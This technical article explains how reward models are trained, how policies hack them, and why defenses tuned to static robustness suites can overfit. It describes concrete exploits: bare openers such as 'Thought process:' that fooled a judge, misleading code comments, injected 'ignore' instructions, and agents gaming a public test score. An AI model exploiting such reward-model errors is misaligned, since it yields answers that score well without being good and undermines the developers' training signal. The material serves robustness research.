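# Overfitting of reward model defenses to static robustness benchmarks

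## Reward models, their defenses and the suites that test them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use that score in place of human judgment when they train a language model, because people could not grade every answer that a training run produces. Some scores are wrong, and training pushes the language model toward whatever scores highly, including answers that don't deserve it. Developers therefore try to make reward models harder to fool, usually by training them further on answers that fooled them before, and then check the result on a fixed set of test cases. If the result improves, the reward model may have become harder to fool in general, or only in the ways that the test cases cover.

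Most reward models are language models whose last layer outputs a single number. The term also covers process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, and language-model judges, which write a verdict that the training program converts into a reward.

### Learning scores from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data consist of preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

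The Bradley-Terry model turns such a choice into a probability. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, a for the preferred answer and b for the other one. Then

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ).

If the two answers have equal scores, the model gives the observed choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives this loss by maximum likelihood.

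The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 7 from another reward model. Rankings don't have this problem, which is a good reason for test suites to use them. More importantly here, the loss directly constrains scores only for answers like those in the preference pairs.

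### Training a policy against the scores

The policy is the language model in training. Write π for it and π₀ for its starting point. The usual objective is to

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where the prompts x come from a training set and the answers y from the current policy. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers that π itself produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy drifts, and β sets the price of drifting.

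This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Suppose the starting policy produces a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries, the reward model scores it five points above every ordinary answer, and β is 0.5. The solution multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^10, about 22,000, so it makes up more than two thirds of the policy's output. Real training only approximates this solution, but an initially rare bad answer can still become common if its score is high enough. A simpler form of policy optimization involves no training. It draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a larger N can make answers that exploit the reward model's errors easier to find.

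Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores with answers that are bad by the reference judgment, which is whatever the experimenter takes as the truth, such as human ratings or checkable solutions. These answers are called exploits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an example in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy to answer questions, with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge. The judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and a "yes" earned a reward of 1. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. When the researchers later submitted "Thought process:" as the whole response to a set of general-knowledge questions, the same judge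 accepted it 67% of the time.

### Two kinds of static suite

A static suite is a fixed set of exploits or altered inputs chosen without access to the reward model under test. Suites come in two kinds, each with its own scoring rule.

Rewriting suites change the wording of a test item without changing which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrites items from RewardBench, an established collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A rewrite may paraphrase the prompt and both answers, add typos ("Dolphin anw shark" for an item that asks for two ocean animals), or put ten quotation marks on either side of each text. Stray quotation marks could justify a lower score because they look sloppy, but they make both answers look equally sloppy. The ranking should therefore stay the same, meaning that r(x, a) should exceed r(x, b) exactly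 when r(x′, a′) exceeds r(x′, b′), where the primes mark the rewritten versions.

The score is the drop in ranking accuracy from the original pairs to the rewritten ones. A reward model that ranks 90% of the original pairs correctly and 78% of the rewritten pairs has a drop of 12 points. The drop is a net figure, so it can be smaller than the share of rankings that changed. The same 12 points would result if rewriting turned 14% of the pairs from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, which changes 16% of the rankings. A defense can also shrink the drop by lowering accuracy on the original pairs, so the drop should be reported with the original accuracy.

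The other kind of suite contains matched pairs of a good answer and an exploit that resembles it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, in which the exploit keeps the length, structure and register of the good answer but contains a single fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat in a legal answer. The score is the gold-preference rate, the share of pairs in which the good answer scores strictly higher. Random scoring would give 50%. Subtracting the rate from 100% gives an attack success rate, provided "success" means that the exploit scores at least as high as the good answer.

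That criterion compares an exploit with one carefully written good answer, but a policy in training gains from any exploit that scores above its own ordinary answers, which may be mediocre. A reward model can therefore rank every matched pair correctly and still reward the policy for moving from mediocre answers to exploits. For judges that return only yes or no, there may be no pair to compare, and testers instead count how often the judge accepts an empty or wrong answer.

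### Defenses and suite overfitting

A defense is a change to a reward model meant to lower the scores of exploits. Zhao and colleagues built one against the empty openers. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled that sentence incorrect. They trained a judge on the combined 180,000 examples. On a benchmark of open-ended reasoning questions, the new judge accepted "Thought process:" 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a judge trained from the same base model on only the original data. Other defenses penalize a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently, or edit its last layer without further training.

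Researchers then report results for their defenses on the available suites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for instance, proposes a training method called CROME and reports its results on reWordBench. Using a common suite is sensible because it lets readers compare methods, but it also gives researchers a reason to make each new method do well on that particular suite.

A defense overfits a suite when its gain on the suite is much larger than its gain on exploits found outside it. The gain is the attack success rate before the defense minus the rate after it. Outside the suite, both rates are measured with the same reward model, success criterion and budget. For a rewriting suite, the gain on the suite is instead the reduction in the accuracy drop.

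There is no agreed threshold for a "much larger" gain. If an outside attack succeeded only 5% of the time before the defense, the defense can reduce its success by at most 5 points, so evaluations should report relative reductions alongside differences in points. The definition also compares gains rather than final success rates, so a defense can leave the reward model easy to fool without having overfitted. For example, a defense that cuts attack success from 90% to 50% on the suite and from 95% to 55% outside it has gained 40 points in both cases.

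Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training data but badly on new data from the same task, while an overoptimizing policy does improve at its objective, which is a poor measure of the goal. Here, the defense overfits and the policy overoptimizes. Overfitting can lead to overoptimization, because a defense that covers only the suite leaves exploits for the policy to find, but each needs to be demonstrated separately.

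### Three claims that need separate evidence

Criticism of static suites tends to run together three claims, which the labels weak prediction, score inflation and real protection keep apart.

Weak prediction is the claim that a suite score poorly predicts how a reward model behaves under optimization, even if the reward model never trained on anything like the suite. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained against it, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of differing quality. In one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy after reinforcement learning, though all eight policies finished within 1.2 points of one another, so there was little difference to predict. *What Makes a Reward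 Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a reason, which is that accuracy depends on the answer pairs used to measure it. During policy training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, while benchmark pairs come from elsewhere. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, cites the same imperfect link between static ranking accuracy and behavior after optimization. Most of this evidence concerns accuracy benchmarks, so it plausibly extends to robustness suites, but that needs its own test.

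Score inflation occurs when training on a suite, or on very similar material, raises the score more than it improves the underlying ability. The clearest controlled evidence for it comes from language models, not reward models. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on items that matched benchmark questions in content but not in wording. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on other questions from the same benchmark that the models had not trained on, but most of the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks of similar skills. Holding back some of a suite's items is therefore a weak safeguard, because the held-back items share the suite's characteristics and scores on them can be inflated too.

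Such training may still provide real protection by making a reward model harder to fool outside the suite. Wu and colleagues report that training on paraphrases alone also reduced the damage from other kinds of rewrite. Zhao and colleagues added truncated first sentences to their training data and checked that none of their test phrases appeared among them. Their judge became less likely to accept bare punctuation, which looks rather different from those added examples.

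All three claims can be true at once, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A study of twenty undefended reward models might find no correlation between suite scores and exploits outside the suite, but it would not show how training on the suite changes any one of those models. Proof that a score is inflated does not show whether outside exploits also became rarer. If they did, the suite score would still not be a reliable measure of how much. To establish suite overfitting, an experimenter needs to measure the same reward model before and after the defense, both on the suite and against outside exploits.

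### How far outside the suite

Attacks outside the suite differ from those in it by varying degrees, and a defense may withstand the more similar ones but fail against the rest. The most similar are new items from a known attack family, which is a group of exploits that share a mechanism, such as character edits or empty opening phrases. For example, a defense trained on 500 answers that cite invented legal authorities is tested on 500 new ones, and it can pass by learning superficial features of those answers.

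Testing a defense against new families of attack is harder. The tester keeps a whole mechanism out of the defense's training data and out of every tuning decision, including when to stop training. A result on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads, shows that a defense can improve against familiar attacks without improving against new families. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trained a model on attacks that another model had learned to generate. Attack success fell on attacks like those in training, but robustness to held-out strategies did not improve, and an average measure of useful work under those held-out attacks fell from 44.5% to 40.8%. The generated attacks had clustered around two templates, so the large training set contained little variety.

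The most demanding level of testing is an adaptive attack, in which someone searches for exploits against the defended reward model and uses its scores to guide the search. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), such a search raised the attack success rate from about 1% to 100%. Static suites cannot reach this level because their tests are fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own rewrites, which they designed by hand without reference to any model, and they expect learned, targeted rewrites to do more damage. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models in a similar progression, from fixed perturbations to optimized attacks to full policy training. Policy training also uses the scores to search, but the KL penalty keeps it near ordinary text, so it may never reach the exploits that an unconstrained search finds. Passing a more demanding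 level does not guarantee passing the ones below it, since a weak search can miss an exploit that a good held-out family contains.

The invented figures below describe one reward model before and after a defense. An attack succeeds if the model scores the exploit at least as high as a good answer to the same prompt.

| Source of the exploits | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
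| New items of families used in training | 46% | 3% | 43 points |
| A held-out family | 41% | 29% | 12 points |
| Adaptive attack, 1,000 scored attempts per prompt | 97% | 94% | 3 points |

A developer who tested only on new items from the trained families would report that the defense removed 93% of successful attacks, but it removed only 3% of those found by the search. This is a severe case of suite overfitting as defined above, although the defense did provide some real protection, 12 points, against the held-out family, whose mechanism it was not trained on. If the search had made 20 attempts per prompt instead of 1,000, the same defense might have cut its success considerably, because the exploits that are easiest to find had been removed.

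## Why passing a fixed suite does not bound what an optimizer can find

A defense can look strong against 20 attempts and weak against 1,000 because a suite averages the reward model's mistakes over a fixed collection of responses, while a search, or a policy in training, moves toward the responses where the mistakes are largest. The search or policy can reach those responses even if they contribute almost nothing to the average.

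### Average error and optimized error

Write e(x, y) for the amount by which the reward model overrates response y to prompt x, and q for the distribution that the suite's responses come from. The two quantities are then

suite error = E[ e(x, y) ], with y drawn from q,

optimized error = E[ e(x, y) ], with y drawn from π,

where π is the policy after optimization. Unlike q, π depends on the reward model.

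The optimized error equals the average under q of e(x, y) multiplied by the ratio π(y|x) / q(y|x), so a rare mistake counts heavily once the policy makes it common. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

optimized error ≤ √( C · E[ e(x, y)² ] ),

where the expectation is over q and C is the average of π(y|x) / q(y|x) over the policy's own responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this inequality with the starting policy in the place of q.

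Suppose a reward model overrates 0.1% of responses by one point and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is 0.001. A policy that writes only the overrated responses has C = 1,000, so the bound is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which is also the policy's actual error. If the suite contains no example of some kind of exploit, C is infinite for a policy that uses it, and the inequality gives no limit.

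For best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from a good comparison policy by two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more samples are likelier to include a good response. The other grows as √(n · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under the starting policy. They also construct cases where the shortfall grows as √(n · ε²). These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do better, but we can't conclude that from a low ε² alone.

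### A best-of-n example

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses is an exploit that outscores every ordinary response. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever its samples contain one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n, or 63% for n = 1,000.

Two defenses can both remove 99% of the exploits on a suite but leave very different amounts of exploit mass, the total probability that the starting policy gives to exploits. A defense removes an exploit when it pushes the exploit's score below those of ordinary responses. In case A, the defense removes 99% of all exploit mass and leaves 1%. In case B, the suite covers only half of the exploit mass, and the defense removes 99% of that half. It leaves the other 50% and 1% of the covered half, or 50.5% in total.

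| | Exploits per million responses | Chance of an exploit in 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a 63% chance | KL bound at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| Case A | 10 | 1% | 100,000 | 10.5 nats |
| Case B | 505 | 40% | 1,980 | 6.6 nats |

The last column uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy. By this measure, A delays exploitation by about 4.6 nats and B by about 0.7.

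In general, a defense that leaves a share f of the exploit mass delays the optimizer by about ln(1/f) nats. If the suite covers a share c, even a perfect suite score guarantees a delay of only ln(1/(1 − c)), which is 0.7 nats for half coverage and 2.3 nats for 90%. This guarantee depends on c, which cannot be inferred from the suite score. Raising case B's suite score from 99% to 100% would lower exploits from 505 to 500 per million.

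The example assumes that samples are independent draws from an unchanging policy, that exploits are equally common on every prompt, and that the defense creates no new exploits and leaves ordinary scores unchanged. It also treats the difference between two upper bounds as the difference between the true divergences. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact when each response is very improbable, as is the case for long responses. The bound can be far too high for short ones. With only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit. Even if all of the exploit probability is on one string, such as "Thought process:", the true divergence is only about 0.03 nats below the bound in each row of the table, provided each other response is rare, so the delays hold.

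### Reinforcement learning and overoptimization curves

Reinforcement learning breaks the first of those assumptions, since each update changes the policy that produces the next samples. An exploit that turns up once becomes more likely to turn up again. The size of the exploit's reward model score also matters, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores.

The figures in nats also don't carry over to other optimization methods. The lowest-KL policy that writes exploits 63% of the time raises their probability and leaves the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. It requires 3.7 nats with no defense, 6.6 in case A and 4.1 in case B, so the delays shrink to 2.9 and 0.4 nats. Actual training uses far more KL than this minimum. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n,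 both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

That paper is the origin of the overoptimization curve. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, the "gold" reward. It rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

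best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors catch up with it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss, which is an average error, hold up equally well under optimization. This gives averages some support, but the proxies differed only in size and amount of data, and nobody had trained them against selected exploits. Such training can lower the error in one region and leave it high in another, which is how cases A and B differ. They also warn that the curves may break down once policies can actively manipulate the reward model.

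*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. Overoptimization can therefore occur without one.

The other extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain in true reward is at most

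σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the true reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy can't do better than chance among responses that the data never touched. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), more optimization brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting errors. A hundred times as many comparisons support only 4.6 more nats.

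In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Peak gold reward followed √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy under best-of-n, though ln M fitted almost as well at 0.990. The theorem assumes that whoever picks the comparisons knows nothing about the rewards. A defense's training data violate that assumption because developers pick exploits that the reward model gets wrong, so the law doesn't determine how much KL a given number of exploits allows.

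### Accuracy on whose responses?

An average also depends on whose responses it includes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of response pairs. Some pairs were written by the policy itself, a small language model called Pythia-2.8B, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A stronger reward model supplied the reference rankings. The model trained only on the policy's own pairs ranked 66.0% of such pairs correctly and 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs. The model trained only on UltraFeedback scored 58.7% and 76.2%. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would favor the second model by 13 points, even though it ranks the policy's own responses less accurately.

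High accuracy on the right responses still isn't enough, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no signal about how to improve. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

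To test this, the researchers compressed the reference reward's scores without changing their ranking. The resulting reward had 100% accuracy but a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models, all on a common scale. Policies trained against it improved more slowly than those trained against less accurate models. The compression would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

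A defense that penalizes score differences between reworded answers may also compress scores in general. A suite based on rankings would not detect this. A short training run might even make the defense look good, because the policy would change little and so find few exploits. Comparing policies at equal gains in reference reward, as well as after equal numbers of steps, would expose the problem.

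### Choosing on the same test set

A suite score can become inflated even if nobody trains on the suite. Developers use it to choose between checkpoints, loss weights and whole methods, and part of each winner's lead is luck. If 100 checkpoints each let through 10% of exploits in the long run and are tested on 500 exploits, the standard error of each measured rate is 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring checkpoint would show a rate of about 6.6% despite being no better than the rest. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same items, which makes the effect smaller in practice.

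Reusing a test set causes more overfitting when each new attempt depends on earlier scores. If someone fixes k methods in advance and tests them on n items, the largest error in their scores grows only as √(ln k / n). An adaptive competitor can produce a much larger error, for example by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above chance and combining them by majority vote. The combination scores well on the test set but does no better than chance on new data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) notes that on an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow as √k.

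Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so submitters learn nothing from small lucky gains. The error of the reported best score is then at most of order (ln k / n)^(1/3). Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 but this bound by only 1.26. The drawback is that most submissions never get a score of their own. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defends this by arguing that a researcher cares only about whether a model has improved on the previous best.

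In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) solve a more general version of the problem with a procedure called Thresholdout. It computes each result on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two agree closely, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, the number of held-out examples, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. Both methods need an organizer who keeps the test answers private, so neither can protect a suite that developers download and run themselves.

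Automated research makes k larger. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with a public test score and a hidden one. In one task the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% accuracy. Judges classified 16% of decisions on that task as reward hacking, and in the hacked runs public accuracy exceeded hidden accuracy by a median of 25 points. Some of this came from reading the public labels directly, and some from repeated optimization against the public score.

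The guarantees of Dwork and of Blum and Hardt hold even if the analyst is hostile. They require the test items to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they ensure an accurate estimate of average performance on that distribution. An adaptive attack doesn't draw its inputs from a fixed distribution, so a perfectly run leaderboard would report the suite error correctly but leave the optimized error unknown. Many suites also fail the independence requirement, since 500 exploits built from five templates carry less information than 500 independent ones.

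### When a partial defense is enough

Some of the remaining exploits may not matter in training. An attacker can submit any text, but a policy must produce an exploit before it can learn from the reward. Suppose a training run samples 50,000 responses and the policy stays close to its starting behavior, apart from any exploit it discovers. The expected number of exploits sampled would be 0.5 in case A and about 25 in case B. Defense A might well be sufficient for that run, even though a thorough search would defeat it.

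Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version of this point in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They compare a policy trained on an imperfect reward with one trained on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on responses that the starting policy rarely produces. The policies stay close for a limited time, even if training uses exact gradients that include every possible response, because each response contributes to the gradient in proportion to its current probability. The result applies to a simplified policy with a single prompt. The permitted probability of the misjudged responses shrinks exponentially with training time, so a defense that suffices for a short run may fail in a longer one.

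A KL limit adds protection by restricting how often a policy can use improbable exploits. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha overrates. Their highest-scoring sequence had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the language model Llama 2-chat. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Such an attack can succeed every time in a direct test and still be useless to a policy under a KL limit.

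In Case B, writing the remaining exploits in 10% of responses would require a KL divergence of only 0.4 nats, so a tight KL limit would not exclude them if training found them. Whether a partial defense suffices therefore depends on how probable the remaining exploits are under the policy. A tester can estimate this by sampling from the policy and having a trusted judge check the highest-scoring responses.

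It also depends on how high the exploits score. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then score near t on a fraction c/t of its responses. That adds about c to the average reward however large t is, while the KL cost approaches zero as t grows. The true quality of the responses need not improve. The two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, and a bounded reward, such as a judge's yes or no, prevents the problem.

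A developer can also change the optimizer. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. The new penalty grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so it is much larger when a very rare response becomes common. On grade-school math problems, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n increased, while their method maintained its performance. The method's guarantee covers undiscovered exploits if the reward model's average error on the starting policy's own responses is small.

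## Training on meaning-preserving rewrites

Wu and colleagues published reWordBench together with a defense against rewording, which is among the best-documented partial defenses. They trained a reward model on paraphrases and tested it on paraphrases and 27 other kinds of rewrite, so their results give some indication of whether training against one attack family helps against others.

### What the suite changes

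reWordBench applies 28 transformations to RewardBench items. Nine are fixed templates, such as the rows of quotation marks described earlier, a random Twitter handle at the end of each text, or a prompt in rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Ten imitate noise from ordinary use. These include paraphrases by a language model, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, typos, and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The remaining nine target code, mathematics or safety items. One of them adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one, which changes nothing about how either program runs.

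Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench ranking. Seven output a score, and three are language models that name the better answer. Adding quotation marks lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 points for any of the ten, while paraphrasing lowered it by 8 to 16 points. The Cyrillic letters lowered all ten to between 51% and 63%, not far above guessing, although a human reader would see no difference. The misleading code comments lowered one model's accuracy from 96% to 10%. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

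The best-known result concerns mathematics. In RewardBench, the correct solution always has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always has it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, the largest drop among the ten models. The median drop was about 10 points, and one model improved by 0.9. Correct solutions lost reward and incorrect ones gained it, so the format was clearly influencing the scores. Wu and colleagues read this as overfitting to the answer formats. The result doesn't prove that anyone trained on RewardBench, since a reward model could also have learned to score boxed answers higher from other mathematics data.

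Two features of the suite limit what it can show about policy training. Eight of the 28 transformations alter only the prompt, which a policy doesn't write. Most of the others alter both answers in the same way, so they measure whether noise disturbs a ranking, not whether a policy could raise its reward by adding the noise to its own answer. Wu and colleagues also found that some transformations changed raw scores a lot while barely affecting accuracy, and they warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable.

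### The paraphrase penalty

The defense starts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of conversations with human ratings of each response. Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases every response, under instructions to keep the style and to leave the meaning completely unchanged. The reward model then scores both versions. Write y for the original response, ỹ for its paraphrase and s for the human rating. Training minimizes the average of

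( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )².

The first term is ordinary regression on the rating. The second is the penalty, which grows with the difference between the two scores, and α sets its strength. Wu and colleagues used α = 10 for their main results. They compared this with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more rated example and minimizes

( r(x, y) − s )² + ( r(x, ỹ) − s )².

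Both losses are zero when both scores equal s, but they penalize errors differently. Suppose people rated a response 3, and the reward model gives the original a 3 and the paraphrase a 4. The augmentation loss is 1, and the penalty loss is 10. If the reward model gives both versions a 4, the augmentation loss rises to 2 and the penalty loss falls to 1. The penalty loss is therefore lower when the model makes the same error on both wordings than when it scores only one of them correctly.

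A simplified case shows why this might help with rewrites that training never covered. Let the score be w · f, where f is a single surface feature of the response, such as the use of a stock phrase, and let both f and the ratings have mean zero. Paraphrasing changes f by some amount Δ. The weight that minimizes the loss is then

w = E[ f · s ] / ( E[ f² ] + α · E[ Δ² ] ).

If E[Δ²] is a tenth of E[f²], setting α to 10 halves the weight. A feature that paraphrasing doesn't change keeps its full weight. The reward model therefore relies less on features that paraphrasing changes, and typos or stray punctuation may change some of the same features. However, the formula shrinks the weight of these features even when they indicate quality, so we should expect some loss of accuracy on the original items.

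### Reading the results

That loss appears in all four RewardBench categories. The table lists each figure for the standard reward model first, then for the one with the penalty. The last column is derived by dividing the drop by how far original accuracy exceeds 50%.

| Category | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on rewritten items | Drop in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
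| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 35% → 20% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 81% → 53% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 27% → 20% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 57% → 45% |

On Chat, the drop in accuracy from original to rewritten items shrank by 7.4 points. Higher accuracy on the rewritten items accounts for 4.3 of those points, and lower accuracy on the originals accounts for the other 3.1. Wu and colleagues highlight Chat Hard, a set of conversations with subtler differences, because the penalty cut the drop there by roughly half. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals.

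On Safety, the drop from original to rewritten items shrank by 3.4 points even though the penalty made the reward model worse at both, because accuracy fell by 5.7 points on the originals and by only 2.2 on the rewrites. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety items. But it contains no explicit coding or arithmetic items either, and the penalty improved accuracy on rewritten Reasoning items. The penalty may also have made the reward model less sensitive to the stock phrases that make refusals easy to recognize, and a refusal is often the right answer to a safety item. They didn't test this explanation.

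Plain augmentation helped less, raising accuracy on rewritten inputs to 80.8% for Chat and 67.0% for Reasoning, but only from 54.1% to 54.6% for Chat Hard. The penalty thus improves accuracy beyond what the extra data achieves alone.

### How a weaker model gets a smaller drop

A reward model that ranks answers by coin flip scores 50% before and after rewriting, so its accuracy drop is zero. If coin flips replace the standard reward model's rankings on a random half of the Chat items, its accuracy falls to 71.8% on the originals and 64.2% on the rewrites, and its drop shrinks to 7.7 points. Measured by this drop, the half-random model is slightly more robust than the model with the penalty.

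If rewriting turns a share ε of the rankings into coin flips, a model with original accuracy a has a drop of ε · (a − 0.5). Two models with the same ε can therefore have very different drops, and the less accurate one has the smaller drop. Dividing the drop by a − 0.5, as in the table's last column, recovers ε. By this measure, the penalty made rankings more stable on Safety, where ε fell from 27% to 20%, but the reward model was less accurate on safety items than it had been before. The formula assumes that rewriting adds random noise, which is wrong for changes like the misleading code comments, because they push accuracy far below 50%.

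This problem occurred with QRM-Llama3.1-8B, one of the ten models in the original survey. It ranked only about 71% of the original items correctly, and its accuracy rose under 15 of the 28 transformations. Adding five empty clauses such as "and true is true" to the end of each text raised accuracy by 12.9 points, and adding a "# bad" comment to every line of both programs raised it by 22. These gains aren't evidence of robustness, but they cancel out losses elsewhere when the drops are averaged.

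Wu and colleagues point out that a perfectly robust reward model of low quality would be useless, and they report both accuracies alongside the drop. Accuracy on rewritten items is a better single figure than the drop, since guessing at random can't raise it unless the model is already below chance. Reporting how many rankings went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, and were right both times would be more informative still. The published averages don't determine how many were right both times. On Chat, that share could be anywhere from 73% to 83% for the model with the penalty.

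### Evidence that the protection is real

Despite this drawback, there is a good case that the penalty taught the reward model something general. On Chat Hard, the average drop on transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop on paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. The same language model wrote the paraphrases for training and for the test, so if the defense had only fitted that kind of rewrite, most of the gain would have been on the test paraphrases.

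The clearest example is a transformation that quotes the better answer at the start of the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore it. The standard reward model then ranked only 28.2% of pairs correctly, apparently because it gave a lower score to the answer that matched the quoted text. With the penalty, accuracy on these items rose to 65.8% at α = 10 and 72.0% at α = 20. Accuracy on the originals fell from 85.5% without the penalty to 82.6% at α = 10 and 80.2% at α = 20. A general weakening of the model can't explain the improvement on the transformed items, because noise would have raised accuracy to 50% at most. The training data contained nothing similar, since Wu and colleagues paraphrased only responses and this transformation changes only the prompt.

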